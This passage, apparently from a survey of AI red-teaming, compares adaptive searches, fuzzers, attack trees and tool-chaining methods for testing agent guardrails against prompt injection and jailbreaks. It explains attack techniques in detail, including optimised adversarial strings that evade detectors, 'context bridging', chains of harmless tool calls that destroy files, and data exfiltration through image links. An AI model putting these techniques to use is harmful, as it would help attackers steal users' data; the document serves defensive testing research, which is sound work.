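| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
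| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini column is the best argument for adaptive testing. The template never worked on that model, so a company testing with it would have seen a perfect score with any guardrail or none. The search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the guardrail. But the two numbers in each cell reflect different amounts of effort, because the template is a single fixed text, while the search could make up to 800 attempts and needed only one success.

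The search's success rate stayed below 90% in every test with GPT-5 Mini or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try one. The PIGuard filter also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Against MELON on Llama, the search reached 76% without information about the hidden second run. With a full description of the defence, it produced injections that applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

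The study left out an important kind of guardrail, in which the agent chooses its tools or plans its actions before it reads any outside text. The tool restriction that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo is one example. Nasr and colleagues skipped these defences because injections were bound to fail in most of their chosen cases, and they add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results are therefore evidence against filters, protective prompts and resistance learned in training, but not against firm limits on what an agent can do.

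In the human contest, participants typed an injection into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and saw whether the attack worked. Nobody told them which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. A $200 prize for the shortest successful injection in each challenge encouraged them to keep improving their attacks. They broke every challenge, though some were very difficult. With GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter, the success rate across submissions rounded to 0.0%.

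The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Less than a year later, GPT-Red outperformed human red teamers, which suggests that automated attackers have improved quickly. It doesn't prove that they have overtaken people, because the scenarios and the model were different.

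### Eight agent defences and the access needed to break them

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested agents running on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, with 100 cases from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool-using tasks. Half the cases contained planted instructions to take a directly harmful action, such as making a payment, and the other half contained instructions to find private data and send it to the attacker.

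The attack added a string of text *S* to the planted instruction. An algorithm repeatedly changed *S* to raise the probability that the agent's next output would begin with a call to the attacker's tool. In other words, it minimised

L_attack = −log P(target output | user's request, planted instruction + *S*).

When the agent also had a detector, the algorithm minimised a weighted sum, αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect, in which the second term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless. Other defences required different changes. For example, one filter rejected text that looked like gibberish, so Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that produces readable strings.

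Without any defence or added string, the planted instructions succeeded in 56% of cases with Vicuna and 9% with Llama. Most defences lowered these rates, one of them to 12% with Vicuna. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 50% against all eight defences on Vicuna and the six that Zhan and colleagues could apply to Llama.

They also compared strings that the algorithm had optimised against an undefended agent with strings optimised against the defence. Against the gibberish filter on Vicuna, the first kind succeeded in 24% of cases and the second in 76%. When the defence paraphrased incoming text before Llama read it, the rates were 8% and 54%. Both kinds were heavily optimised, so most of the difference probably comes from tailoring the attack to the defence.

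These attacks needed full access to the agent's model, the defence and the prompts. Few outsiders have that access for a commercial product, although anyone can get it for an open-weight model and a published filter. The strings also influenced only the agent's first action, so they helped much less when an attack needed a second step to send off the stolen data. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and acknowledge that a combination might have been harder to beat.

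### Does the attacker have an unfair advantage?

Critics can reasonably object that no real attacker would have this much access or so many attempts. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break, and that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can defeat it with a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary processors. Where their search succeeded, it also typically needed only 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence, though it did receive scores that an outsider wouldn't see, including the filters' confidence.

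The vending machine is a better answer, because GPT-Red practised on a simulation. Someone who wants to attack the office assistant could buy the same product, fill it with invented customers and practise in private. A company that has built its assistant from scratch is less exposed to this, as long as outsiders can't find out enough to copy it. Even in a copy, an attacker might lack some of the feedback that researchers use. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains an attacker on AgentDojo, rewards it partly for letting the user's task succeed, and acknowledges that attackers can see whether the task succeeded only in an environment they control.

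### Refusals, repeatability and cost

An attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks. When Chao and colleagues tried three models as PAIR's attacker, GPT-3.5 did worst, succeeding on 69% of goals compared with 88% for the open-weight model Mixtral. They suspected that its safety training was the cause, though it also had more trouble with the required format. Testers can avoid refusals by using a model without such training, as Nasr and colleagues did for their reinforcement learning attack, or by training one for the purpose, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company keeps internal to prevent misuse. A company that uses a commercial chatbot as the attacker should check how often it refused, because otherwise the refusals will look like successes for the guardrail.

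Repeatability is a more serious weakness. Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs of the search. Training a new attacker for each target, as in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, also means that two systems never face quite the same attacker. Attackers can also get worse with practice. The attacker in *RedEvoAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps written notes on which techniques work and accepts a revision only if it improves results on a set of validation cases. In one experiment, revisions raised its validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, while its final test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

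Testers can reduce these problems by fixing the attacker's budget and starting point and repeating each run. They can also save successful attacks and replay them later. Gray Swan does something similar when it uses attacks from its contests in the fixed tests of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But nothing makes the attacker as constant as Martin's script. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded that no standard procedure would be enough, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. The success of general search programs on LLMs suggests that this is now less true, but Nasr and colleagues still used three scoring rules in their reinforcement-learning attacks, depending on the defence.

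*RedEvoAgent* also contains some evidence in favour of fixed attacks. When the model MiniMax-M2.5 ran inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 93.2% of cases on one benchmark, and the best fixed technique succeeded in 91.8%. Another fixed technique succeeded in 40.4%, which was worse than making the harmful request plainly (72.5%). When the same model ran inside OpenAI's Codex, the best fixed technique fell to 81.1%, while an adaptive attacker that had practised there reached 92.8%. A fixed attack can therefore succeed nearly as often as an adaptive one, but testers have to find out which fixed attack works on their system.

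The cost of an adaptive test varies widely. In 2023, a typical successful PAIR attack on the open-weight model Vicuna cost less than $0.03. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. These were jailbreaks, not attacks on agents with tools. Training an attacker costs more. The *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* runs used five data-centre processors for each target, and GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. Most companies couldn't afford to train anything like GPT-Red, but many that now test only with personas could afford a search that needs a hundred or so attempts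 per case.

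## The case for fuzzing

Software testers have used fuzzing, a form of automated search, since 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues fed random characters to Unix programs to see which ones crashed. A modern fuzzer starts with a pool of seeds, which for an image viewer might be a few valid picture files. It picks a seed, changes some of its bytes, and opens the result in the viewer. If the new file makes the program do something it hasn't done before, the fuzzer adds the file to the pool. It repeats this process, often thousands of times a second. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fuzzing AI agents.

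Much of this success comes from reusing files that didn't break anything. Most fuzzers track code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run, and keep any file that reaches new code. Suppose the viewer crashes only on a compressed picture with a faulty colour table. A random change is unlikely to produce both features. But if a change produces a compressed picture, the viewer runs its decompression code for the first time and the fuzzer keeps the file. Later changes to that file only have to corrupt the colour table.

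Code coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing an agent. The office assistant's software runs much the same code whether the model answers a customer or forwards the customer's record to a stranger, because the model makes that choice and the surrounding program carries it out. After a few ordinary tasks, a fuzzer would find almost no new code to reach. Random byte changes don't help either, because they turn an email into gibberish that the model ignores. To fuzz language models, researchers needed other ways to mutate text and decide which variants to keep.

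### GPTFuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to mutate 77 seed templates, which were jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, each with a gap for a harmful question. ChatGPT could rephrase a template, shorten it, extend it, write another in the same style, or merge it with a different one. GPTFuzzer then filled the gap, sent the text to a chat model, used a small trained classifier to classify the answer, and kept the new template only if the jailbreak had worked.

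Some seeds are much more productive than others, so fuzzers need a rule for choosing among them. GPTFuzzer builds on a common one, which gives each seed the score

r̄ + c√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where r̄ is the seed's average reward, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen this seed, and c is a constant. A seed therefore scores well if its mutations have often succeeded or if the fuzzer has rarely tried it. Yu and colleagues found that the rule could still get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Their version keeps a family tree of templates, sometimes goes back to an ancestor, and gives smaller rewards to long lines of descent.

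Llama 2 7B resisted the original templates best. All 77 together got it to answer only 54 of 100 harmful questions. GPTFuzzer then had up to 500 attempts at each of the other 46. Starting from the five best templates, it succeeded on all of them, after an average of 22 attempts. It also succeeded on 21 of them when it started only from templates that had failed on every question. A static replay would have made those templates look worthless, even though some needed only a few changes to work.

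The rule for choosing seeds made a large difference. In a longer test with 50,000 queries, GPTFuzzer's five best templates together succeeded on 87 of the 100 questions. When the fuzzer chose seeds at random, with the same number of queries, its five best templates succeeded on 55.

### AgentVigil

GPTFuzzer's targets had no tools. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, used similar mutations for indirect injection, where the attacker learns only whether a planted text worked. AgentVigil gets more out of that signal by trying each text on many cases. The text's score is

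(cases broken + *C* × cases broken for the first time) / cases tried,

where *C* sets the size of the bonus for new cases. With *C* = 1, a text that breaks 6 of 20 cases, including 2 that no earlier text had broken, scores 0.40. A text that breaks 7 familiar cases scores 0.35. The bonus keeps the fuzzer from collecting endless texts that all work on the same easy cases.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentVigil on 142 AgentDojo cases against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini. AgentDojo's own attack texts succeeded in 38% of cases and AgentVigil succeeded in 71%. Most of the improvement came from better seeds, because the texts the researchers had collected from other papers and websites succeeded in 63% of cases before any fuzzing. When AgentVigil started from AgentDojo's texts instead, it stopped improving after about four of its ten rounds. On VWA-adv, a set of web-browsing tasks, the collected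 seeds succeeded in 54% of cases with GPT-4o, and fuzzing raised this to 70%.

A company might want to fuzz one agent and reuse the results on others. Wang and colleagues took the five best texts from the o3-mini runs and tried them on 173 new AgentDojo cases. They counted a case as broken if any of the five worked.

| Model behind the agent | AgentDojo's own texts | AgentVigil's five best texts |
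|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

AgentVigil's attack texts worked well on new tasks but poorly on two of the three new models. They also did badly against Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request. With this defence on o3-mini, AgentVigil's texts succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 21% for AgentDojo's. AgentVigil could not adapt its texts in these tests, so the results are not evidence that fuzzing the new target directly would fail. But a company that saves a fuzzer's best attacks and replays them on another system is running a static test tuned to the original system.

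### VeriGrey

A failed attack on an agent leaves more evidence than one on a chat model, because the agent may have called some of the tools the attack needed before it stopped. VeriGrey uses this evidence by logging the name and arguments of every tool call, which requires developers to add a few lines to the agent's software. Outsiders usually can't change that software, so VeriGrey is for companies that test their own agents. Software testers call it a *greybox* fuzzer because it uses some information from inside the target. GPTFuzzer and AgentVigil are *black-box* fuzzers, which don't use such information.

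After each run, VeriGrey compares the sequence of tool calls with every earlier sequence and keeps the planted text if the sequence is new. It then assigns the text one mutation for causing a new kind of tool call, one for a new pair of consecutive calls, and one for a new sequence. An LLM writes the mutations. Its input includes the failed text, the tool calls that followed, and a guess at the user's task. It is instructed to make the attacker's goal look like a necessary part of that task, a technique Zhang and colleagues call context bridging.

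Zhang and colleagues gave VeriGrey 100 runs of the agent for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, to achieve as many of the attacker's goals as it could. Each task had 8.7 goals on average. With GPT-4.1 behind the agent, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the goals at least once, compared with 37.7% for a simpler black-box fuzzer. The gap was smaller with Qwen3 235B (81.7% and 67.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (47.4% and 36.8%). The researchers wrote the simpler fuzzer themselves because AgentVigil's code wasn't available. It kept every text and mutated each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring, so these figures don't show how VeriGrey would compare with AgentVigil.

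Context bridging contributed more to VeriGrey's advantage than feedback from tool calls did. With GPT-4.1, the success rate fell to 44.0% without context bridging and to 59.6% without the feedback. The feedback helped most on the hardest goals, which tend to need the most steps. It raised the success rate on those goals from 21.6% to 43.3%.

One of the tests on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, shows why. The goal was to get the agent to extract private login keys from a folder outside its project. Twice the agent accepted the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. The agent used a new command each time, which counts as new behaviour, and VeriGrey eventually found a text that worked. A fuzzer that recorded only success would have treated these near misses as refusals. VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals and the simpler fuzzer achieved six. Neither could get the agent to schedule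 a recurring download, because the agent first had to install the scheduling program and none of the planted texts got it to do that.

VeriGrey also improved attacks that people had already released. OpenClaw is a personal assistant whose users share add-ons called skills. Zhang and colleagues took ten skills containing malicious instructions from the public registry. In their original form, only one worked on each of the three models tested. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

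VeriGrey's advantage over simpler fuzzing depended on the guardrail. In a smaller AgentDojo test, VeriGrey achieved 65.2% of goals against Prompt Sandwiching, while the simpler fuzzer achieved 17.4%. When the agent had to choose its tools before reading any outside text, VeriGrey achieved 17.4% and the simpler fuzzer 12.8%.

### What each signal rewards

Suppose a tester plants three notes in a customer's record, each meant to make the office assistant email the record to a stranger. None of them works. With note A, the assistant ignores the instruction and answers the user. With note B, it looks up the stranger's address and then stops. With note C, it checks the calendar for no clear reason and then answers the user.

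A fuzzer like GPTFuzzer, which keeps only successes, would discard all three. AgentVigil would give each a score of zero for this case, although it might still favour one that had worked elsewhere. A tester who had listed the steps of the attack could give B partial credit for completing one. VeriGrey would keep both B and C, provided their tool calls were new. Rewarding novelty means testers don't have to work out the steps in advance, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that is getting closer to success from one that only makes the agent behave oddly. Because VeriGrey also logs the arguments of each call, even a search for a different name could count as new.

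Novelty and AgentVigil's bonus may both fall short against recent models. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Gemini 3.7 Flash, VeriGrey succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts and AgentXploit, a fuzzer from AgentVigil's developers, in at most 0.3%. VeriGrey had achieved 67.8% of its goals in an earlier test on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that figure is the share of goals achieved at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A fuzzer that achieved each of nine goals once in a total of 100 runs would score 100% by the older measure and 9% by the newer one. Even so, 0.7% is less than one success per 100 runs, so the newer model was clearly much harder to break. Both fuzzers kept the user's task fixed and changed only the planted text, which may no longer be enough.

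### Martin as a seed

Scripted personas can supply a fuzzer with seeds, such as Martin's claim that his manager approved his request as part of a handover. An LLM could rephrase that message, shorten it, add details about the handover, or merge it with the fake administrator's story. The fuzzer would keep the versions that led the assistant to search for records outside Martin's accounts, even if it didn't show them to him. The company could try hundreds of versions in an afternoon and find out whether the assistant resists false claims of approval or only the words that Martin happened to use. (AgentVigil's seeds also include personas, but of another kind, in texts that tell the target model to play a character.)

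In all these versions, Martin would still falsely claim authority through the chat window. His third tactic, asking for the records one at a time, might be missing from the test, because it takes several messages and these fuzzers mutate one text at a time. Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn templates into single messages to save queries. They acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates tend to share the structure of their seeds, which makes it hard to discover new patterns of attack.

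A score for variety can hide the problem because, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, many such scores measure differences in wording, so superficial edits can raise them. They report that Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding new manipulation techniques but not for new wordings. The equivalent for Martin would be to mutate other parts of his profile, such as where he leaves his message and which tool he wants the assistant to use. If the company doesn't do this, it has to write more seeds.

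### Estimating what the fuzzer has missed

A fuzzer can run indefinitely, so testers need some basis for stopping. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed one from ecology, treating each test run as a trapped insect and each kind of behaviour as a species. Ecologists judge how many species they have missed by how often they have caught each one. They have probably missed few if almost every species has turned up many times, but if many have turned up only once, the next insect has a good chance of being a new species.

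The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour at about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour seen exactly once. Suppose the company runs 200 independent attacks on the office assistant and finds eight kinds of failure, three of which occurred once. The estimated chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure is 3/200, or 1.5%. To see why, imagine shuffling the 200 runs. The chance that the last one shows a kind of failure seen in none of the others is 3/200. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three kinds of failure, and the true chance could easily be half or twice as large.

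Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed. The Chao1 estimator adds

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

to the number already found, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If two of the eight failures occurred twice, the formula adds 199/200 × 9/4, or about 2.2, which suggests that about two more kinds remain.

Böhme tried these methods on a real fuzzer, AFL, as it tested a program that reads image files. He counted the different paths inputs took through the code, so he could make an estimate even though nothing had crashed. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once, so he estimated the chance that the next input would take a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was below 1 in a million.

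The formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the chance of each kind of failure stays the same throughout. An LLM playing Martin could meet these conditions if it started every conversation afresh. AgentVigil and VeriGrey violate them by design, because they use earlier results to choose the next attack. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. As the fuzzer adds useful seeds to its pool, the chance of finding a particular failure goes up, as it did with the login keys on Gemini CLI. An estimate based on all the runs includes many from before the fuzzer had those seeds, so it comes out too low. Böhme and his colleagues found that an engineer who trusted this estimate might stop the test when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

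Good-Turing can also overestimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which one unusual run reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. Good-Turing counts each piece as a separate discovery, so its estimated probability of finding something new rises above 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper's method instead counts the runs that contain at least one thing seen in no other run. If the three rare failures in the office assistant had all occurred in the same run, this method would give 1/200, or 0.5%, where Good-Turing gives 1.5%. In tests with adaptive fuzzers, the method also reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

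No correction can extend the estimate to attacks that the fuzzer cannot generate. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its seeds and mutations. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also limits the estimate to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. The 1.5% for the office assistant might therefore be a fair estimate for more rewritings of Martin's messages in the chat window. But if Martin can also leave an instruction in a customer note, his chance of success there could be 1% or 90%, and the 200 runs provide no evidence about it.

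## The case for attack trees and attack maps

Someone has to notice a route like the customer note before a fuzzer can test it. People can look for such routes on paper with an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's goal and lists the ways to reach it.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. These are OR branches, because any one of them is enough. To eavesdrop on the combination, the attacker has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination. These two steps form an AND branch, which fails if either step fails. The branches divide until they end in leaves, which are actions the tester doesn't break down further.

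Testers can then give each leaf a value and calculate the value of the goal. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR branch is possible when at least one of its options is, and an AND branch only when all its steps are. Costs pass up the tree in a similar way:

cost of OR = min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

cost of AND = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to pay a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the company paid that person more and the price of a bribe rose to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to make threats would then be cheaper.

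### A tree for the office assistant

For the office assistant, the attacker's goal might be to get a customer's file out of the company. The tree below has three steps joined by AND, with OR options under each. The names in brackets show which personas reach each leaf: Martin, Victor (the fake administrator) or Nina (the anxious new employee). The tree and its numbers are illustrative.

1. An instruction to release the file reaches the assistant
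   - in the chat window (Martin, Victor, Nina)
   - in an incoming email
   - in a note on a customer record
   - in a shared document
2. The assistant obtains the file
   - by looking up the customer's record (Martin, Victor, Nina)
   - by finding a copy in old emails
3. The file leaves the company
   - in an email to an outside address (Martin)
   - in the chat, where the attacker copies it (Martin, Victor, Nina)
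   - in a folder that outsiders can open

The tree has nine leaves, and choosing one from each step gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Six of these don't work because the attacker hides the instruction in an email, note or document, but the answer appears in the chat, where only an honest employee sees the file. The tree doesn't record which leaves fit together, so testers have to remove these six themselves, which leaves 18 routes.

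The three personas reach four of the nine leaves but only two of the 18 routes, and Martin covers both by himself. None of the three sends the assistant an email, so the filter on incoming email goes untested. The company can find this out in an afternoon with a whiteboard, before running any attack. It can also see that Martin would cover a third route if he left his instruction in a customer note and had the file emailed out.

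But the tree doesn't show whether any of the routes would work. The email filter might catch every hidden instruction or none of them. A tester can write "possible" beside that leaf, but this is a guess until someone attacks the filter.

### Ratings for a real agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents attack trees for OpenClaw, the personal assistant with add-on skills. Its example is a software developer who uses OpenClaw, with access to the customer database, to answer customers' emails. In one tree, a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. The attacker has to both manipulate the agent and get the data out.

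They rated the likelihood of each leaf as low, moderate or high, instead of giving it a cost. An OR branch takes the highest rating among its options, because the attacker will choose the easiest. An AND branch takes the lowest rating among its steps. They then combined the likelihood with the severity of the harm to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

With OpenClaw's default settings, the score was 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access blocked one route for stolen data, but the score stayed at 9 because two others remained. The agent's email tool runs outside the sandbox, and the agent's replies in the chat app Telegram can include an image link with the stolen data in the address, which the app sends out when it loads the image. Limiting who could receive email and cleaning up links in replies lowered the score to 3. The rating for manipulation stayed high because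 the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

This is a good argument for drawing the tree, since a company that tested only the sandbox might have thought the problem was solved. The ratings are expert judgements, though, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest calibrating them with red-teaming results. They also acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when an attacker has several moderately good options. For example, if three independent ways out each worked 30% of the time, at least one would work 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, but the rule would rate the three no higher than a single one.

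### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the search that Morasso and colleagues extended with personas. TAP adds two steps, branching and pruning, to PAIR. In branching, the attacking model writes several variations of each prompt. In pruning, an evaluating model discards the weakest, some of them before they reach the target. The branches are versions of a prompt, all with the same goal and all sent through the same chat window, so TAP doesn't map a system, despite its name.

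TAP succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Branching accounted for much of the improvement. When the attacking model wrote only one variation per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

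Those targets were chatbots. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, researchers at ETH Zurich adapted TAP to plant text in AgentDojo. They used 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker's goals, added no defences, and had GPT-5 write the attacks. One version of TAP wrote a separate injection for each pair, while the other used 18 training pairs to develop reusable wording that could be placed around any attacker's goal. The researchers ran each search four times and tried each resulting injection six times.

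| Target | Injections | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written for each pair | 4.5% | about 14% |
| GPT-5 | Reusable | 4.7% | 30% |

The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B was far easier to attack, with success rates of 44.6% and 45.2%. Claims of authority often worked on it at the first attempt, while GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like ordinary business documents or a necessary step in the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details, which stopped many attacks.

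The success of the reusable injections depended heavily on which model wrote them. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate fell to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B and 0.4% on GPT-5. The evaluating model, which scored each attack from the agent's first response, was unreliable. Of the attacks on GPT-5 that it counted as successes, only 29% had achieved their goal according to AgentDojo's own check. A better evaluator might therefore have helped the search find more successful attacks.

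The reusable injections never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the training pairs, although they lost little of their effect there on Qwen3-4B. A company that used TAP to test attacks through its assistant's email could therefore learn little about attacks through shared documents. In all these tests, AgentDojo specified where the planted text went and what it had to achieve, so TAP can thoroughly test a leaf of an attack tree but can't add new leaves.

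### Chains of harmless tool calls

The tree for the office assistant is simple enough to draw by hand, but an assistant with hundreds of tools has far too many routes for that. Some of those routes use only actions that look innocent. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because there is now a copy, and finally to clear out all the compressed files. Each request sounds reasonable, but together they destroy the document. A guardrail that checks one tool call at a time may approve every step.

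STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, builds such chains automatically. One model plans a sequence of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. Another runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding user messages that would lead to the early calls. An attacking model then has up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call, and it adapts them to the agent's replies. The attacker is the user, as Martin is, and knows the tools and the stored data.

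Across 483 cases, the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against eight models, including GPT-4.1. However, Li and colleagues gave the agent an invented conversation in which it had already cooperated, rather than having it carry out the early steps. They argue that a real attacker could sometimes forge such a history, for instance by taking over an account. On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the invented history and 72.8% of the time when the attacker made only the final request.

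STAC was much less successful with real tools. Li and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to a working file system and web browser and gave the attacker only the tools' descriptions. On 32 tasks, STAC succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an attacker that improvised. The test is small, but it suggests that planning the attack in advance helps even when the attacker can't see the stored data.

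### Routes from tool dependencies

STAC uses a model to generate the chains, and models may keep generating familiar combinations of tools. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *X-AgentRed* by building a map of the tools first. Their simulated system had 914 tools from 30 services, such as Gmail, Slack and the payment company Stripe. For each tool, a model listed what it needs before it can run, what it changes or reveals, and what harm could follow. A file-sharing tool, for example, needs an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to share. Sharing the document gives the recipient access to it, which may expose private information.

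The program drew an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first could supply something the second needed. For instance, the tool that creates documents supplies what the file-sharing tool needs. The map had 29,367 arrows. To find a route, the program picked a tool that could cause a chosen harm and followed arrows backwards at random. A model then wrote a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the route could lead to that harm.

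In one case, a user asked the agent to sort out a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. The agent went through payment records, orders and support tickets, then posted the customer's details to a Slack channel that an outside debt-collection company also had access to. Nobody had asked for anything improper, so attacker personas like Martin, Victor and Nina would be unlikely to expose this failure.

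Jung and colleagues compared X-AgentRed with STAC and with TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones and revises its prompts after each failure. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four models. A scenario counted as harmful only if two judging models both classified the agent as having done harm and all the user's requests as innocent. A tool counted as covered if the agent used it at least once, even if no harm followed.

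| Target | X-AgentRed: harmful scenarios | X-AgentRed: tools covered | STAC: harmful scenarios | STAC: tools covered | TRACE: harmful scenarios | TRACE: tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 37.1% | 6.0% | 15.1% | 0.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 47.6% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 43.8% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 34.6% |
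| Average | 19.2% | 41.5% | 10.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% | 23.7% |

STAC's average of 10.5% is far below the 91.2% that Li and colleagues reported. In this comparison, STAC had to get the agent to carry out every step, with no invented history. The models were also newer and the judging was stricter.

X-AgentRed found more harm than STAC on every model, but its lead was small on Claude Opus 4.8, and Jung and colleagues ran each test only once. X-AgentRed's wider coverage partly reflects longer tasks, since its agents made an average of 23.2 tool calls per scenario and STAC's made 7.8. The results also depend heavily on the judges. One judge accepted 46.0% of X-AgentRed's scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol as harmful, and the other accepted 23.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote all the tools' responses, so the tests didn't involve any real services.

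X-AgentRed learns from its runs in two ways. When a route leads to harm, it swaps some of the less important tools for their neighbours on the map and tries again. When a route gets stuck, it corrects its list of what the blocked tool needs and rebuilds the earlier steps. These changes helped, but the map was already useful without them, since 16.5% of scenarios led to harm in the first round of 50 per model, before any feedback.

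However, the conversations were adaptive, with a model writing the user's messages after the opening request in response to what the agent had done. The judges found evidence of harm from the opening request in only 1.1% of scenarios. Jung and colleagues didn't test how much the follow-ups contributed, so a fixed script based on the same map might find much less harm.

### Routes that nobody thought of

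A tree contains only the attacks that its authors thought of. Schneier concedes that they may always have forgotten one, and recommends passing the tree to other people for additions, possibly over several months. *MUZZLE*, a paper by Syros, Rose and colleagues on attacking web-browsing agents, similarly criticises tests in which people choose by hand where to plant the attack. The office assistant's tree, for example, leaves out the image link that Van hamme and colleagues included in theirs. If the company's chat window loads images automatically, an image link in an answer to an honest employee can send the file out of the company. Adding this leaf raises the number of routes from 18 to 26.

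One remedy is to build the tree from the system itself. The company could list the tools the assistant can call, the folders and records its account can open, and the places where an outsider can leave text for it to read. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) automated a version of this at Amazon Web Services. Their program reads an application's source code, describes its components and data flows, and has a model propose threats and draw a tree for each one. Another program checks that each threat refers to components found in the code. Experts can correct the results at three points along the way.

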